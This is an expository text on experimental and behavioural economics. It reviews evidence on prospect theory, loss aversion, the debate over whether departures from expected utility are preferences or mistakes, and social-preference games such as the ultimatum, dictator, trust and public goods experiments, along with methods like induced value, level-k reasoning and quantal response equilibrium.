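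The weights also explain the choices about 2,400 pounds. Going from a 99 per cent chance to certainty adds about 0.09 to the weight, while going from 33 to 34 per cent adds only about 0.005, so the missing percentage point matters far more in the first choice than in the second. With these numbers, however, the theory doesn't predict Allais's original choice of A over B. B's chance of a prize five times as large is too attractive, unless the value of extra money falls much faster once the sums reach millions.

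Loss aversion explains Rabin's bets. If we ignore the slight curvature and assume that losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, a person refuses an even bet to lose 100 dollars unless she can gain more than 225, and an even bet to lose 1,000 unless she can gain more than 2,250. Her caution stays in proportion to the stakes because her reference point moves as she gets richer or poorer. Like Samuelson's colleague, she refuses to risk 100 dollars to gain 200 but accepts a hundred such bets together, because she would almost never lose money overall. But if the bets come one a day and she judges each by itself, she may refuse all hundred.

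The 1979 findings have held up well. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues put the original choices to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing little except the currency. They replicated 94 per cent of the individual items and 12 of the 13 comparisons between choices, though some effects were weaker than in 1979. Because the original sums were hypothetical, this is evidence that the answers are stable across countries, but less direct evidence of what people do with their own money.

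Many more studies have measured loss aversion. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean coefficient of 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Few features of the studies' designs changed the coefficient much, but it does depend on which studies are included. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018) analysed a narrower set of 19 studies and found a coefficient of 1.31.

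### Preferences or mistakes?

This behaviour could reflect what people want, or mistakes they make in working out what a gamble is worth. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) introduces a way to separate the two explanations.

Subjects saw 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 each and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one box drawn at random. In the "mirror" version, they would receive the average of all the boxes, which in this example is $22.50 for certain. Subjects chose between the boxes and a rising list of fixed sums of money, and the sum at which they switched to the money was their valuation. The mirror version has no risk, so no attitude to risk can justify valuing the boxes in this example at anything but $22.50.

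Yet subjects overvalued mirrors of the 10 per cent gamble and undervalued mirrors of the 90 per cent gamble, just as they had with the lotteries. Averaged over the tasks, the fourfold pattern was 97 per cent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 80 per cent as strong. People whose valuations were further off in one version tended to be further off in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. Oprea concluded that much of the behavior behind prospect theory comes from the difficulty of valuing something made up of several parts. With students as subjects and stakes five times as high, the fourfold pattern was weaker in both versions. It was 82 per cent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 54 per cent as strong.

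Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed the data and attributed the results to a confusing experiment. Three quarters of the subjects had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median valuation of a mirror was its exact value, while the median valuations of lotteries still followed prospect theory. Simonsohn adds on the blog Data Colada that 21 per cent of subjects, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier studies, gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 per cent chance of 25 dollars above a 90 per cent chance of the same amount.

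Confusion can also produce what looks like the fourfold pattern. A subject who picks at random from a list of values from 0 to 25 dollars gives 12.50 on average, which is far too much for the 10 per cent gamble and far too little for the 90 per cent one. This objection applies beyond Oprea's experiment, because many estimates of probability weighting come from such lists. It doesn't apply to the 1979 choices, most of which were between two options. Random answers to a choice between two options pull the result towards an even split, so they cannot create a majority of 82 per cent.

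In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea replied that the comprehension questions were meant to train people, and that error rates fell sharply as subjects worked through them. Even among those who made no errors, the *mean* valuation of mirrors differed from the exact value in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries remained. Simonsohn (2025), in *"Complexity" 2*, defended using the median because a few extreme answers can move a mean. That is a fair reason not to read the mean as the typical person's valuation, but it does not rebut Oprea's other point, that about three quarters of the errors were in the same direction.

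Further experiments have produced conflicting results. Oprea cites one by Ferdinand Vieider in which people chose between two options and treated mirrors almost exactly like lotteries. A similar experiment by George Wu, one of the critics, found large differences between the two. Wu (2025) also described a replication by Li, Liu, Niu and Wang in which an experimenter read the instructions aloud. More than 90 per cent of subjects then valued mirrors correctly, compared with 61 per cent when the instructions were not read aloud, but their valuations of lotteries still followed the prospect-theory pattern. If that result holds up, difficulty exaggerates the pattern in many experiments but doesn't create it.

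Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that mirrors can produce the pattern but denies that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky derived their value function from general facts about perception, such as people's tendency to judge brightness or temperature by changes, and they expected it to apply to riskless choices too. They also called some of its consequences "normatively unacceptable". Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada*, says the experiment was never meant to replace prospect theory with complexity. Both sides therefore accept prospect theory as a description of choices, but they disagree about whether those choices show what people want.

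### Which assumption each finding breaks

People who refuse to stake a fortune on the St Petersburg game, or who pay more for house insurance than they get back on average, violate only the assumption that utility rises in proportion to money. An economist can replace money with a curved function of money and keep everything that rests on expected utility.

The choices people make in Allais's problem violate expected utility theory itself. Refusing small bets also conflicts with the theory if utility depends on total wealth. An economist could still average utility over the possible outcomes by attaching it to gains and losses instead, but then the same bank balance can have different utilities depending on what the person had the day before. The economist could no longer predict the choice from the final sums of money alone.

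Valuing a mirror wrongly is an error on almost any view, since the subject gives up money and gets nothing in return. It is less clear how much of the mispricing of lotteries is also error. Even Allais's choices may partly be errors. The statistician Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern expected utility theory, at first made the same choices, then changed one after setting out the tickets in a table like the one above. People may also have no settled preference between two options, in which case there is no right answer for them to miss. Enke and Graeber, in *Note on When are Decisions Improvable*, study people's uncertainty about which choice is best given their own preferences, and admit that they themselves are unsure what share of their savings to put in stocks.

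Even if the departures are errors, the prediction that people maximise money still fails. Someone who values a certain 2.50 dollars at 5 dollars has failed to maximise money in a simple case with no risk. But if she made an error, it is more plausible that she was trying to maximise money, and clearer instructions might change her choice, whereas someone who dislikes losses would still refuse the bet.

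## Do people maximise money when others are affected?

People may have more reasons to pass up money when their choices also determine what someone else earns than when they affect only their own earnings. Economists have tested this mainly in laboratory experiments with real payments, in which strangers interact once and never learn each other's names. Fehr and Charness (2023) explain in *Social Preferences* that anonymous one-time play removes two other motives for sharing, the hope of a favour in return and the wish for a good reputation. In each of these experiments, at least one player can also see which option pays her the most without working out what a gamble is worth or guessing what anyone else will do. If people in her position regularly choose something else, it is hard to explain unless they care about what the other person gets or does.

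### Offers and refusals

Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first ultimatum experiment in 1982. Their subjects divided small sums, such as 4 or 10 German marks. If both players maximise money, the proposer should offer as little as he can. But according to Falk's *Experimental and behavioral economics*, the average offer was 37 per cent of the sum, and 7 of the 21 proposers offered an equal split. When the subjects played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32 per cent and only 2 offered an equal split. Responders rejected 5 of these 21 offers.

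Later experiments produced similar results. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40 per cent of the money on average, and responders rejected 16 per cent of offers. Responders rejected larger shares less often.

Rejections are better evidence against the money-maximising assumption than generous offers are. A generous offer may be selfish, as in the earlier example of a proposer who didn't know the responder's rejection threshold. Self-interest doesn't explain why a responder would reject a positive offer, since she gives up money and will never meet the proposer again.

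The 16 per cent figure also understates how many responders are willing to reject an offer. Most of them received fairly good offers, so the experiments don't show what they would have done with a bad one. Some experimenters avoid this problem by asking responders in advance which offers they would accept. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders were less willing to accept offers in those experiments.

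### Giving when nobody can refuse

The dictator experiment removes the responder's veto. One person, the dictator, divides a sum between herself and a recipient, who must accept the division. A dictator who maximises money keeps the whole sum.

Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis covered more than a hundred papers on the dictator game. Cochard and Flage (2023) report in *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* that Engel found 64 per cent of dictators gave something and the average gift was 28.3 per cent of the sum. That average includes the dictators who gave nothing, so those who did give must have given about 44 per cent on average. Fehr and Charness put the typical average lower, at around 20 per cent. Engel's data include many variations on the basic design, some of which raise giving, such as choosing recipients who seem deserving.

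Proposers thus offer about 12 percentage points more than dictators give. It is tempting to conclude that a typical proposer offers 28 per cent out of generosity and adds 12 because he fears rejection. But dictators differ too much from one another for that. Someone who would give 44 per cent to a powerless stranger has little reason to offer more when the stranger can refuse. The threat of rejection matters most to the 36 per cent who would otherwise give nothing. If the givers' offers stayed the same, these people would have to offer about a third of the sum to bring the average up to 40 per cent:

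0.64 × 44 + 0.36 × 33 ≈ 40.

Some proposers could be maximising money in both experiments. The calculation is rough because the two averages come from different experiments with different subjects, but it suggests that fear of rejection explains most of what some proposers offer and very little of what others offer.

Dictators who give and responders who reject both sacrifice money, but the dictator makes a stranger richer, while a responder who rejects a 90/10 split makes the proposer 90 dollars poorer. Fehr and Charness point out that simple altruism cannot explain both choices, since an altruist who valued the proposer's money would have even more reason to accept. Simple spite cannot explain both either, because a spiteful dictator would give nothing.

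### Repaying a stranger

In the trust experiment, which Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced in 1995, two players start with 10 dollars each. The sender can give any part of his 10 dollars to the trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee then decides how much to return. If the sender gives everything, the trustee has 40 dollars and can return half, so that each has 20.

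In the trust game, a trustee who maximises money returns nothing, so a sender who expects this sends nothing and both keep their 10 dollars. But 30 of the 32 senders sent something, and they sent 5.16 dollars on average, according to Futility Closet's *The Trust Game* (2021). Fehr and Charness report that trustees send money back when they receive a transfer.

As with ultimatum offers, the first player's choice is hard to interpret. A sender breaks even if the trustee returns a third of the tripled amount. If he expects her to return half, he expects 1.50 back for each dollar he sends, so he would send all 10 dollars if he only wanted the highest expected return. Senders who give up about half may be hedging against a selfish trustee, or they may want to be kind without risking everything. The trustee's choice is easier to interpret because she moves last and could keep any money she returns.

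The amounts also depend on how experimenters run the game. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) collected 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. The amount sent depended on whether the experimenter paid everyone or only a random selection, and whether the other player was real or simulated. The amount returned depended on the multiplier, whether subjects played both roles and whether they were students. Senders also sent less in Africa than in North America. *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier version based on 84 experiments, attributed about 40 per cent of the variation in trust and 30 per cent of the variation in trustworthiness to differences in experimental procedure. We therefore can't infer how far people trust strangers in general from the result of a single trust experiment.

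The gift-exchange experiment turns a similar situation into a market. *Gift exchange and reciprocity in competitive experimental markets* (Fehr, Kirchsteiger and Riedl, 1998) describes a version in which buyers offer prices and any seller can accept. The seller then chooses the quality of the good. Better quality costs her more, and the buyer can't demand it, punish her for withholding it or buy from her again. The buyer and seller could also be an employer who offers a wage and a worker who decides how hard to work.

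If everyone maximises money, sellers always supply the lowest quality. Buyers expect this and, because sellers outnumber them, don't have to pay more than the reservation price, the lowest price at which a seller doesn't lose money.

Suppose the buyer earns (120 − price) × quality, where quality ranges from 0.1 to 1, and the reservation price is 30. At that price and the lowest quality, he earns 90 × 0.1 = 9. If he pays 60 instead, he earns 60 × quality, which is more than 9 if the quality is above 0.15. A buyer who cares only about money will therefore pay double if he expects sellers to respond even slightly to a good price. A seller who has accepted 60 still earns most by supplying the lowest quality.

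Many sellers did respond to higher prices with higher quality, by enough to make high prices profitable for buyers, who offered more than twice the reservation price. Fehr and colleagues also ran a control treatment in which they fixed the quality, so that sellers could not return a favour. The same buyers then tried to push prices down to the reservation price. They seem to have been generous mostly because it was profitable, which depended on sellers who were willing to give up money. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Does Fairness Prevent Market Clearing?* (1993), buyers also paid well above the market-clearing price, expecting good quality in return, and on average they received it.

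### Paying into a common fund

The public goods experiment has more than two players. Suppose that four people receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common fund. Every token in the fund pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whoever contributed it. A player who contributes *c* therefore ends up with

20 − *c* + 0.4 × (total contributions).

Each token a player contributes costs her 1 and returns 0.4 to her, so she loses 0.6 whatever the others do. The group gains, because the token pays 0.4 to each of the four players, or 1.6 in total. Each player ends up with 32 if all four contribute everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. A player who keeps her tokens while the other three contribute everything gets 44 and leaves them with 24 each. If players maximise money, they all contribute nothing.

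John Ledyard's 1995 survey of these experiments found that people typically start by contributing between 40 and 60 per cent of their tokens. When they play repeatedly, contributions usually fall from round to round and are often very low by the last. This decline looks like evidence that people were selfish from the start and needed time to learn what paid best.

Suchon and Théroude (2025), in *Cooperation across the inequality divide*, give the more common explanation, which is that most people are conditional cooperators. They contribute as long as others do, but a minority contributes nothing. Suppose that three of the four players start with 10 tokens and afterwards match the group's average from the previous round, while the fourth never contributes. The average is 7.5 in the first round, 5.6 in the second and 4.2 in the third. By the tenth it is about 0.6. One selfish player has nearly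 emptied the fund, although the other three would have gone on contributing 10 tokens each if the fourth had done the same. (Some early contributions may also come from people who misunderstood the rules.)

In 2000, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter added a second stage to each round of the experiment, in which players saw what everyone had contributed and could pay to reduce one another's earnings. In one treatment, players formed new groups every round, so a player who punished someone would not benefit if that person contributed more later. Players who maximise money would never punish under these conditions, so they would have no punishment to fear and would still contribute nothing. But players often punished those who had contributed little, and contributions stayed much higher than in rounds without punishment.

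Punishment also changes what a selfish player should do. In the example, a player who keeps her 20 tokens while the others contribute theirs gets 44 instead of 32, a gain of 12. If she expects each of the other three to take more than 4 from her, she earns more by contributing everything. So a player who cares only about money may contribute nothing in the version without punishment and all her tokens in the version with it.

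People will pay to punish unfair treatment even when they have lost nothing themselves. In an experiment by Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2004), an observer watched a dictator divide money with a recipient and could then spend some of her own money to reduce the dictator's earnings. Fehr and Charness report that observers punished dictators who had treated the recipient unfairly, whereas a money-maximiser would have kept her money.

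People who contribute to a common fund don't seem to be trying mainly to equalise earnings. Suchon and Théroude pooled data from 24 experiments in which some players started with more tokens than others. Rich players contributed a smaller share of their tokens on average than poor players did, and the gap widened as the starting amounts became more unequal. A rich player who wanted everyone to finish with similar amounts would have contributed a larger share than a poor one. Suchon and Théroude suggest that players try to match the share they expect others to contribute, which means more tokens for a rich player than for a poor one.

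### Fifteen small-scale societies

The subjects of these experiments are usually students at universities in rich countries, whose behaviour might not be typical. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues therefore ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and small farmers, and published the first results in 2001.

People in all 15 societies departed from what the money-maximising assumption predicts. Average offers ranged from 26 per cent of the sum among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. By contrast, Oosterbeek and colleagues found no significant differences between proposers from different regions, although responders did differ.

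The Machiguenga came closest to maximising money. Proposers offered only about a quarter of the sum, and responders rejected almost nothing. But a proposer who wants only money and knows that responders accept nearly everything should offer almost nothing. Either Machiguenga proposers were sharing voluntarily, or they misjudged how their neighbours would respond.

Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some responders rejected offers of more than half the sum. Henrich and his colleagues linked this to local customs of gift-giving, in which accepting a large gift places the receiver under an obligation. These refusals are especially hard to reconcile with the money-maximising assumption because the responders gave up the larger share. The refusals also cannot be a protest against getting too little.

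Differences between the societies were partly related to how people made a living. Offers tended to be higher where people traded more in markets and where their work depended more on cooperation outside the family. The results suggest that people bring expectations from daily life into an experiment. They don't support the idea that people are selfish by nature and learn to share through markets, or that markets corrupt a natural generosity. It would be hard to predict from the rules and the sums at stake alone which society would offer 26 per cent and which 58 per cent.

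### How many people are selfish?

Fehr and Charness (2025) conclude in their review that purely self-interested people are a minority. Much of their evidence comes from the economist Rudolf Kerschbamer's test, in which subjects repeatedly choose between an equal division of money and an unequal one that gives them either more or less than the other person. The cost of helping or harming the other person varies between choices.

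A selfish person always takes the option that pays her more, whatever it does to the other person. An altruistic person will give up some money to make the other richer. An inequality-averse person will pay to make the other richer when she has more, and pay to make the other poorer when she has less. A spiteful person will pay to make the other poorer and will never pay to help. The table shows, in per cent, some of the results that Fehr and Charness collect. The small remainder in each row did not fit any type.

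| Subjects | Selfish | Altruistic | Inequality-averse | Spiteful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 students, Austria | 58.3 | 28.0 | 8.3 | 5.3 |
| 101 students, Poland | 28.7 | 48.5 | 11.9 | 9.8 |
| 885 adults, Denmark | 20.0 | 47.1 | 23.2 | 8.6 |
| 1,000 adults, United States | 16.6 | 27.5 | 41.9 | 8.3 |
| 2,794 adults, Germany | 5.0 | 13.4 | 64.8 | 14.0 |

In all the studies they list that used this test, 29 to 58 per cent of students were selfish, compared with 5 to 20 per cent of people in broader samples of the population. Most of the difference comes from inequality aversion, which is rare among students and common among other adults. Economists who generalised from their students would therefore have overestimated how many people are selfish. Students' subject may matter too. Fehr, Michael Naef and Klaus Schmidt found that most economics and business students preferred a larger total to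 a more equal division, while students of other subjects and junior bank employees mostly preferred equality.

Even within one country, the result can depend on the method. In a larger Danish study, the researchers let a computer sort 3,691 people into groups that had made similar choices, without deciding in advance what the groups would be. It classed 30 per cent as altruistic, 37 per cent as inequality-averse and 33 per cent as "predominantly selfish". The selfish share is well above the 20 per cent in the table. One reason may be that a predominantly selfish person can still make an occasional small sacrifice. Spiteful people were also too few and too varied to form their own group, so the computer placed them in the other groups.

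In *I Choose For You*, Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026) asked American adults to choose between money for themselves and money, or a chance of money, for a stranger. In one series of choices, participants could take a sure sum for themselves or give the stranger a 50 per cent chance of 37 dollars. The sure sum started at nothing and rose by a dollar with each choice. A purely selfish participant would take the money as soon as it reached 1 dollar.

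Agranov and colleagues counted someone as selfish if she put any possible gain of her own ahead of the stranger's in at least two of six such questions. By this rule, 54 of the 267 participants (20 per cent) were selfish in choices about risk, and 31 (12 per cent) were selfish in choices about delayed payments. Only 28 people were selfish in both sets, while 57 were selfish in at least one. The share also changes if the rule requires more or fewer selfish answers.

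This definition of selfishness is very strict. A participant who lets the stranger have the gamble rather than take 1 dollar, but takes 2 dollars when offered them, does not count as selfish. Yet she values the stranger's expected 18.50 dollars at less than 2 dollars of her own. In most business dealings she would behave almost exactly like someone who cares only about money.

The cost of helping matters for the same reason. Someone who would give up 1 dollar for a stranger to receive 5, but not for the stranger to receive 1, keeps everything in an ordinary dictator experiment, where the recipient gets one dollar for each dollar given. Kerschbamer's test can detect this person's altruism because it also includes cheaper ways to help. The 36 per cent of dictators who give nothing may therefore not all be selfish.

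People can also make the selfish choice for unselfish reasons. Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin asked students to choose between 400 units of money each and a division that gave the chooser 375 and the other person 750. Half chose the second option, giving up 25 so that the other person would gain 350. The other half took the equal split, as selfish people would, but some of them may have objected to ending up with half as much as the other person. They might still have shared generously in the dictator game, where the dictator starts with all the money and giving makes the result more equal.

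In an experiment by Alexander Cappelen and colleagues (2007), subjects first invested money, and chance decided whether each subject's investment was multiplied by 4 or 2. Pairs then pooled what they had produced, and each subject proposed how to divide it. Suppose two people invest 100 each, and one produces 400 and the other 200. If the luckier one keeps 400, she may be greedy, or she may think that people are entitled to what they produce. Cappelen and colleagues estimated that 18 per cent of their subjects held this view of fairness. About 44 per cent thought that everyone should get the same, and 38 per cent thought that shares should depend on how much each person had invested. An economist who assumes that fairness means equality will count some of the 18 per cent as selfish.

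Where the money comes from can affect nearly everyone's choice. Todd Cherry, Peter Frykblom and Jason Shogren (2002) had dictators earn the money by answering quiz questions, and arranged the payments so that not even the experimenters could tell who had given what. More than 90 per cent of these dictators gave nothing. Dictators may also give less if the rules let them take money from the recipient. Engel's meta-analysis found no significant effect of this option, but according to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a database of replications, Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann found one when they reanalysed the data in 2014. Some dictators may give mainly to avoid making the meanest choice available, and giving nothing is no longer the meanest choice when they can take money.

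## What has been refuted when players depart from the prediction?

A responder who turns down 10 dollars has not maximised money. But an economist who predicted that the proposer would offer 90/10 and the responder would accept it assumed much more than that people want money. Weibull's *Testing game theory* lists five hypotheses behind that prediction:

1. The responder prefers accepting the 90/10 split to rejecting it.
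2. She acts on her preferences.
3. The proposer knows both of these things, or thinks them likely enough.
4. He prefers an accepted 90/10 split to the equal split.
5. He acts on his preferences and beliefs.

An experiment tests all five together. If the proposer offers an equal split, at least one of them is false, but his offer doesn't show which.

A rejection is more informative, because only the first two hypotheses concern the responder's choice. Weibull points out that players in complex games often fail to act on their preferences. In chess, for example, no one knows the best move from every position. But a responder who compares 10 dollars with nothing can hardly fail to act on her preference, so we should give up the hypothesis that she prefers accepting.

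A responder who rejects a 90/10 offer doesn't refute subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires only that she do what she prefers when her turn comes. Her rejection suggests that the proposer misjudged her or took a risk. Suppose he knows that 60 per cent of responders accept 90/10. If he is risk-neutral, that is enough for him to make the offer. Responders will then reject four such offers in ten, even though everyone is playing an equilibrium of one of Harsanyi's games with types.

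Any experiment tests a theory jointly with the assumptions needed to run the experiment. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem. Smith (2002), in *Method in Experiment*, illustrates it with the complaint that the stakes were too low. If the experimenter raises them and the prediction fails again, a defender of the theory can ask for still higher stakes, and so on without end. If the prediction finally succeeds at fifty times the original stakes, that figure comes from the experiment, because the theory doesn't specify how high the stakes must be. Smith thinks experimenters deal with this sensibly in practice, by designing another experiment around whichever assumption is in doubt. In games, the assumption about preferences is the one most often in doubt.

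### Giving people the preferences the model assumes

One remedy is to create the preferences in the laboratory, using the method of induced value that Vernon Smith set out in *Experimental economics* (1976). The experimenter promises to pay a buyer 8 dollars for an otherwise worthless token. If the buyer gets the token for 5 dollars, she earns 3. The token is worth 8 dollars to her, whatever she thinks of the token itself, so the experimenter can compare the outcome with what the theory predicts for those values.

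The method depends on four conditions. Subjects must always want more money (nonsatiation). Their earnings must depend on what they do (saliency), which rules out paying only a fixed fee for turning up. The earnings must outweigh the effort and boredom of taking part (dominance). And each subject should know only her own payoffs (privacy), so that she can't compare them with anyone else's.

Dominance can fail in mundane ways. In *Incentives*, Cox and Sadiraj describe an experiment in which subjects set selling prices for a gamble by leaving an auction as the price fell. The price started at $16 and dropped by 5 cents a second, so it took 243 seconds to reach the gamble's average value of $3.85. Many subjects playing for imaginary money left early, which made it look as if they valued the gamble very highly. Those playing for real money stayed long enough to give prices that agreed with their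 other choices.

Lawrence Fouraker and Sidney Siegel showed in 1963 why it matters whether subjects' payoffs are private. Their subjects played rival firms. When subjects saw only their own profits, the results supported the equilibrium predicted for profit-maximising firms. When they saw both firms' profits, behaviour varied more, because some subjects tried to raise the joint total and others tried to beat their rival. Fouraker and Siegel could also produce either behaviour by paying a bonus for a high joint profit or for earning more than the rival.

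But an experimenter who wants to test an equilibrium usually has to tell the players each other's payoffs, because the theory assumes that players know them. A responder who is offered 10 dollars without knowing that the proposer keeps 90 is playing a different game. Induced value therefore works well in markets but badly in the ultimatum game.

Weibull suggests measuring preferences instead of inducing them. The experimenter asks each player to rank the game's possible endings, shows everyone the rankings, and lets them revise until nobody wants to make a change. This works best if the same people won't later play the game together. Otherwise, a responder who would accept 10 dollars has a reason to claim she would reject it.

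### Paying in lottery tickets

Induced value gives subjects a reason to want money but leaves their attitude to risk alone. In 1979, Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf tried to control that too, by paying in lottery tickets. A subject who earns *t* tickets out of 100 has a chance of *t*/100 of winning a fixed prize. If she maximises expected utility, her payoff is

(*t*/100) × *u*(prize) + (1 − *t*/100) × *u*(nothing),

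which rises in a straight line with *t* however her utility for money curves. Fifty tickets for certain and a coin toss for 0 or 100 tickets both give her an even chance of the prize, so she should be indifferent between them.

But the method relies on expected utility, which many people violate. With the probability weights that Tversky and Kahneman estimated, the first ten of 100 tickets add 0.19 to the weight of the prize, the next eighty add 0.52 and the last ten add 0.29. Each of the first ten is then worth about three times as much as one of the middle eighty, so the subject isn't risk neutral over tickets.

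Cox and Sadiraj report that tests of the method have produced conflicting results. Reinhard Selten, Abdolkarim Sadrieh and Klaus Abbink found in 1999 that subjects paid in tickets departed further from risk neutrality than subjects paid in money. Glenn Harrison and colleagues found in 2013 that tickets moved choices towards risk neutrality. In an ultimatum experiment by Dale Stahl and Ernan Haruvy, bargaining over tickets instead of money changed neither the offers nor the responses. Risk attitudes may matter little in the ultimatum game, or tickets may just not control them.

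Paying subjects in lottery tickets to control their attitudes to risk, even if it worked perfectly, would not help economists who want to know how well a model predicts ordinary people. Bidders outside the laboratory have their own attitudes to risk, so a theory that works only for subjects paid in tickets may be of little use for predicting their bids.

### Players who stop reasoning early

The alternative is that players do want money but reason imperfectly about how to get it. To test this, economists need games where unusual preferences would make little difference.

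In the guessing game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two thirds of the average wins a fixed prize. The average can't exceed 100, so the target can't exceed about 67. If everybody sees this, nobody chooses more than 67, and the target can't exceed about 44. Repeating the argument leads to the only Nash equilibrium, in which everyone chooses 0. Someone always receives the prize, so a player can't make the group richer by choosing differently. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter either, because, ties aside, she either wins the prize or doesn't.

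When Rosemarie Nagel ran this experiment, published in 1995, the average first choice was about 37, and many choices were near 33 and 22. *Level-k* models predict choices of 33 and 22. A level-0 player chooses at random, so her average choice is 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is level 0 and chooses 33, and a level-2 player assumes that everyone else is level 1 and chooses 22. Most of Nagel's subjects seem to have reasoned for only one or two steps.

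Choosing a number above 0 was not necessarily foolish. With an average of 37, the target is about 25, so a player who worked out the equilibrium and chose 0 would probably have lost. A perfect reasoner who knew how the others thought would have chosen a number close to the target. Much of the prediction's failure therefore comes from what players believe about each other, as in Weibull's third hypothesis. Level-k players all try to win as much money as they can, given their beliefs. The guessing game is therefore evidence against equilibrium but not against the assumption that players maximise money, while the reverse is true of a rejected ultimatum offer.

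Level-k reasoning also can't explain the rejection. A responder who wants money accepts 10 dollars at any level above 0, since she doesn't have to predict what anyone will do.

Mark Fey, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey used a different game, the centipede game, to remove the influence of preferences. Two players take turns to stop or continue, and whoever stops gets the larger share. In many versions the total payout grows as play goes on, so players may continue in the hope of making both of them richer. In this version, the total never grew. According to Cox and Sadiraj, stopping at the first move is the only equilibrium outcome whether players care about their own money, fairness or the total. Yet in the first five matches, players stopped at the first move only 46 per cent of the time in a six-move game and 37 per cent in a ten-move game.

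### When mistakes are cheap

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey's *quantal response equilibrium*, which they introduced in 1995, allows for mistakes of another kind. Players usually choose the better action but sometimes choose a worse one, and the more a mistake would cost them, the less often they make it. In the most common version, the odds of choosing action *a* over action *b* are

e^((*U*ₐ − *U*ᵦ)/*μ*),

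where *U*ₐ and *U*ᵦ are the expected payoffs and *μ* measures how error-prone the players are. If *μ* is 10 cents, a player makes a 5-cent mistake 38 per cent of the time and a 50-cent mistake less than 1 per cent of the time. The word "equilibrium" means that players also expect the right frequency of mistakes from each other.

In 2001, Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt published pairs of games that looked much the same, but standard theory predicted behaviour well in only one game of each pair. The game below is one example, with payoffs in cents and the row player's listed first.

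| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | *X*, 40 | 40, 80 |
| **Bottom** | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

As in Tullock's game, the row player's mix in the Nash equilibrium depends only on the other player's payoffs. Those don't include *X*, so she chooses Top half the time whatever *X* is. When *X* was 80, 48 per cent of row players chose Top, almost exactly as predicted. When Goeree and Holt raised *X* to 320, 96 per cent did, and when they lowered it to 44, only 8 per cent did.

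With *X* at 320, nearly every row player chose Top, so column players did best by choosing Right, which earned about 78 cents on average, against 42 for Left. But 16 per cent of them chose Left, which was enough to make Top the better choice for row players, at about 85 cents against 74 for Bottom. If every column player had chosen Right, Top would have earned only 40 cents. Quantal response equilibrium, with *μ* at 20 cents, predicts a similar pattern, in which 82 per cent of row players choose Top and 22 per cent of column players choose Left, though its figure for Top is well below the actual 96 per cent.

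Column players who chose Left may have done so out of kindness, but the game with *X* at 44 suggests that most choices of this kind were errors. When the row player chose Top, a column player who chose Left gave up 40 cents and made the row player 280 cents richer, and many people make sacrifices on those terms. With *X* at 44, nearly all row players chose Bottom, so a column player who chose Right gave up 40 cents to make the other player only 40 cents richer. Far fewer people would do that out of kindness, but 20 per cent chose Right.

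Another of Goeree and Holt's pairs is harder to interpret. Two players each claim between 180 and 300 cents. Both receive the lower claim, and the higher claimant also pays *R* cents to the lower one. Each player gains by claiming one cent less than the other, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 180, whether *R* is 5 or 180. When *R* was 180, nearly 80 per cent of subjects claimed 180. When *R* was 5, the average claim was 280.

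Undercutting a claim of 300 by one cent gains a player only 4 cents when *R* is 5, but 179 cents when *R* is 180, so a theory in which players make fewer mistakes when mistakes cost them more fits well. But undercutting also costs the other player money. The loss is 6 cents when *R* is 5, or 1.5 cents for each cent gained, and 181 cents when *R* is 180, or about one cent for each cent gained. A player who cared a little about the other's earnings might therefore undercut when *R* is 180 but not when it is 5.

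### What bargainers looked at

Eric Johnson, Colin Camerer and colleagues tried to observe reasoning more directly. Two players bargained over 5 dollars for up to three rounds, and the sum halved after each rejection. If both want only money, the first player would keep practically all of the 1.25 dollars left in round three. The second player must therefore offer him 1.25 of the 2.50 dollars available in round two, and she keeps the other 1.25. So he should offer her 1.25 in round one.

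The computer hid the sums for each round in boxes on a screen and recorded which boxes players opened. Weibull cites the results as hard evidence against backward induction, because many players made decisions in earlier rounds without looking at the sums for later ones. A player who hasn't looked at the sums for the second and third rounds cannot have calculated the equilibrium, whatever her preferences.

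Johnson and colleagues also had subjects play against a computer programmed to maximise its earnings. Offers averaged about $2.11 between human players and $1.84 to the computer. After subjects were taught backward induction, offers to the computer fell to $1.22. So a human opponent accounted for about 27 cents of the excess over the equilibrium offer, and not knowing backward induction accounted for about 62 cents.

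Teaching removed most of the error there, but proposers can go wrong even when they don't have to work out how likely the responder is to accept. In *On the Stochasticity of Ultimatum Games* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2022), proposers made offers to a computer, and some were told the chance that it would accept each one. The lowest offer, which the computer accepted 44 per cent of the time, earned the most on average. Proposers still offered substantially more.

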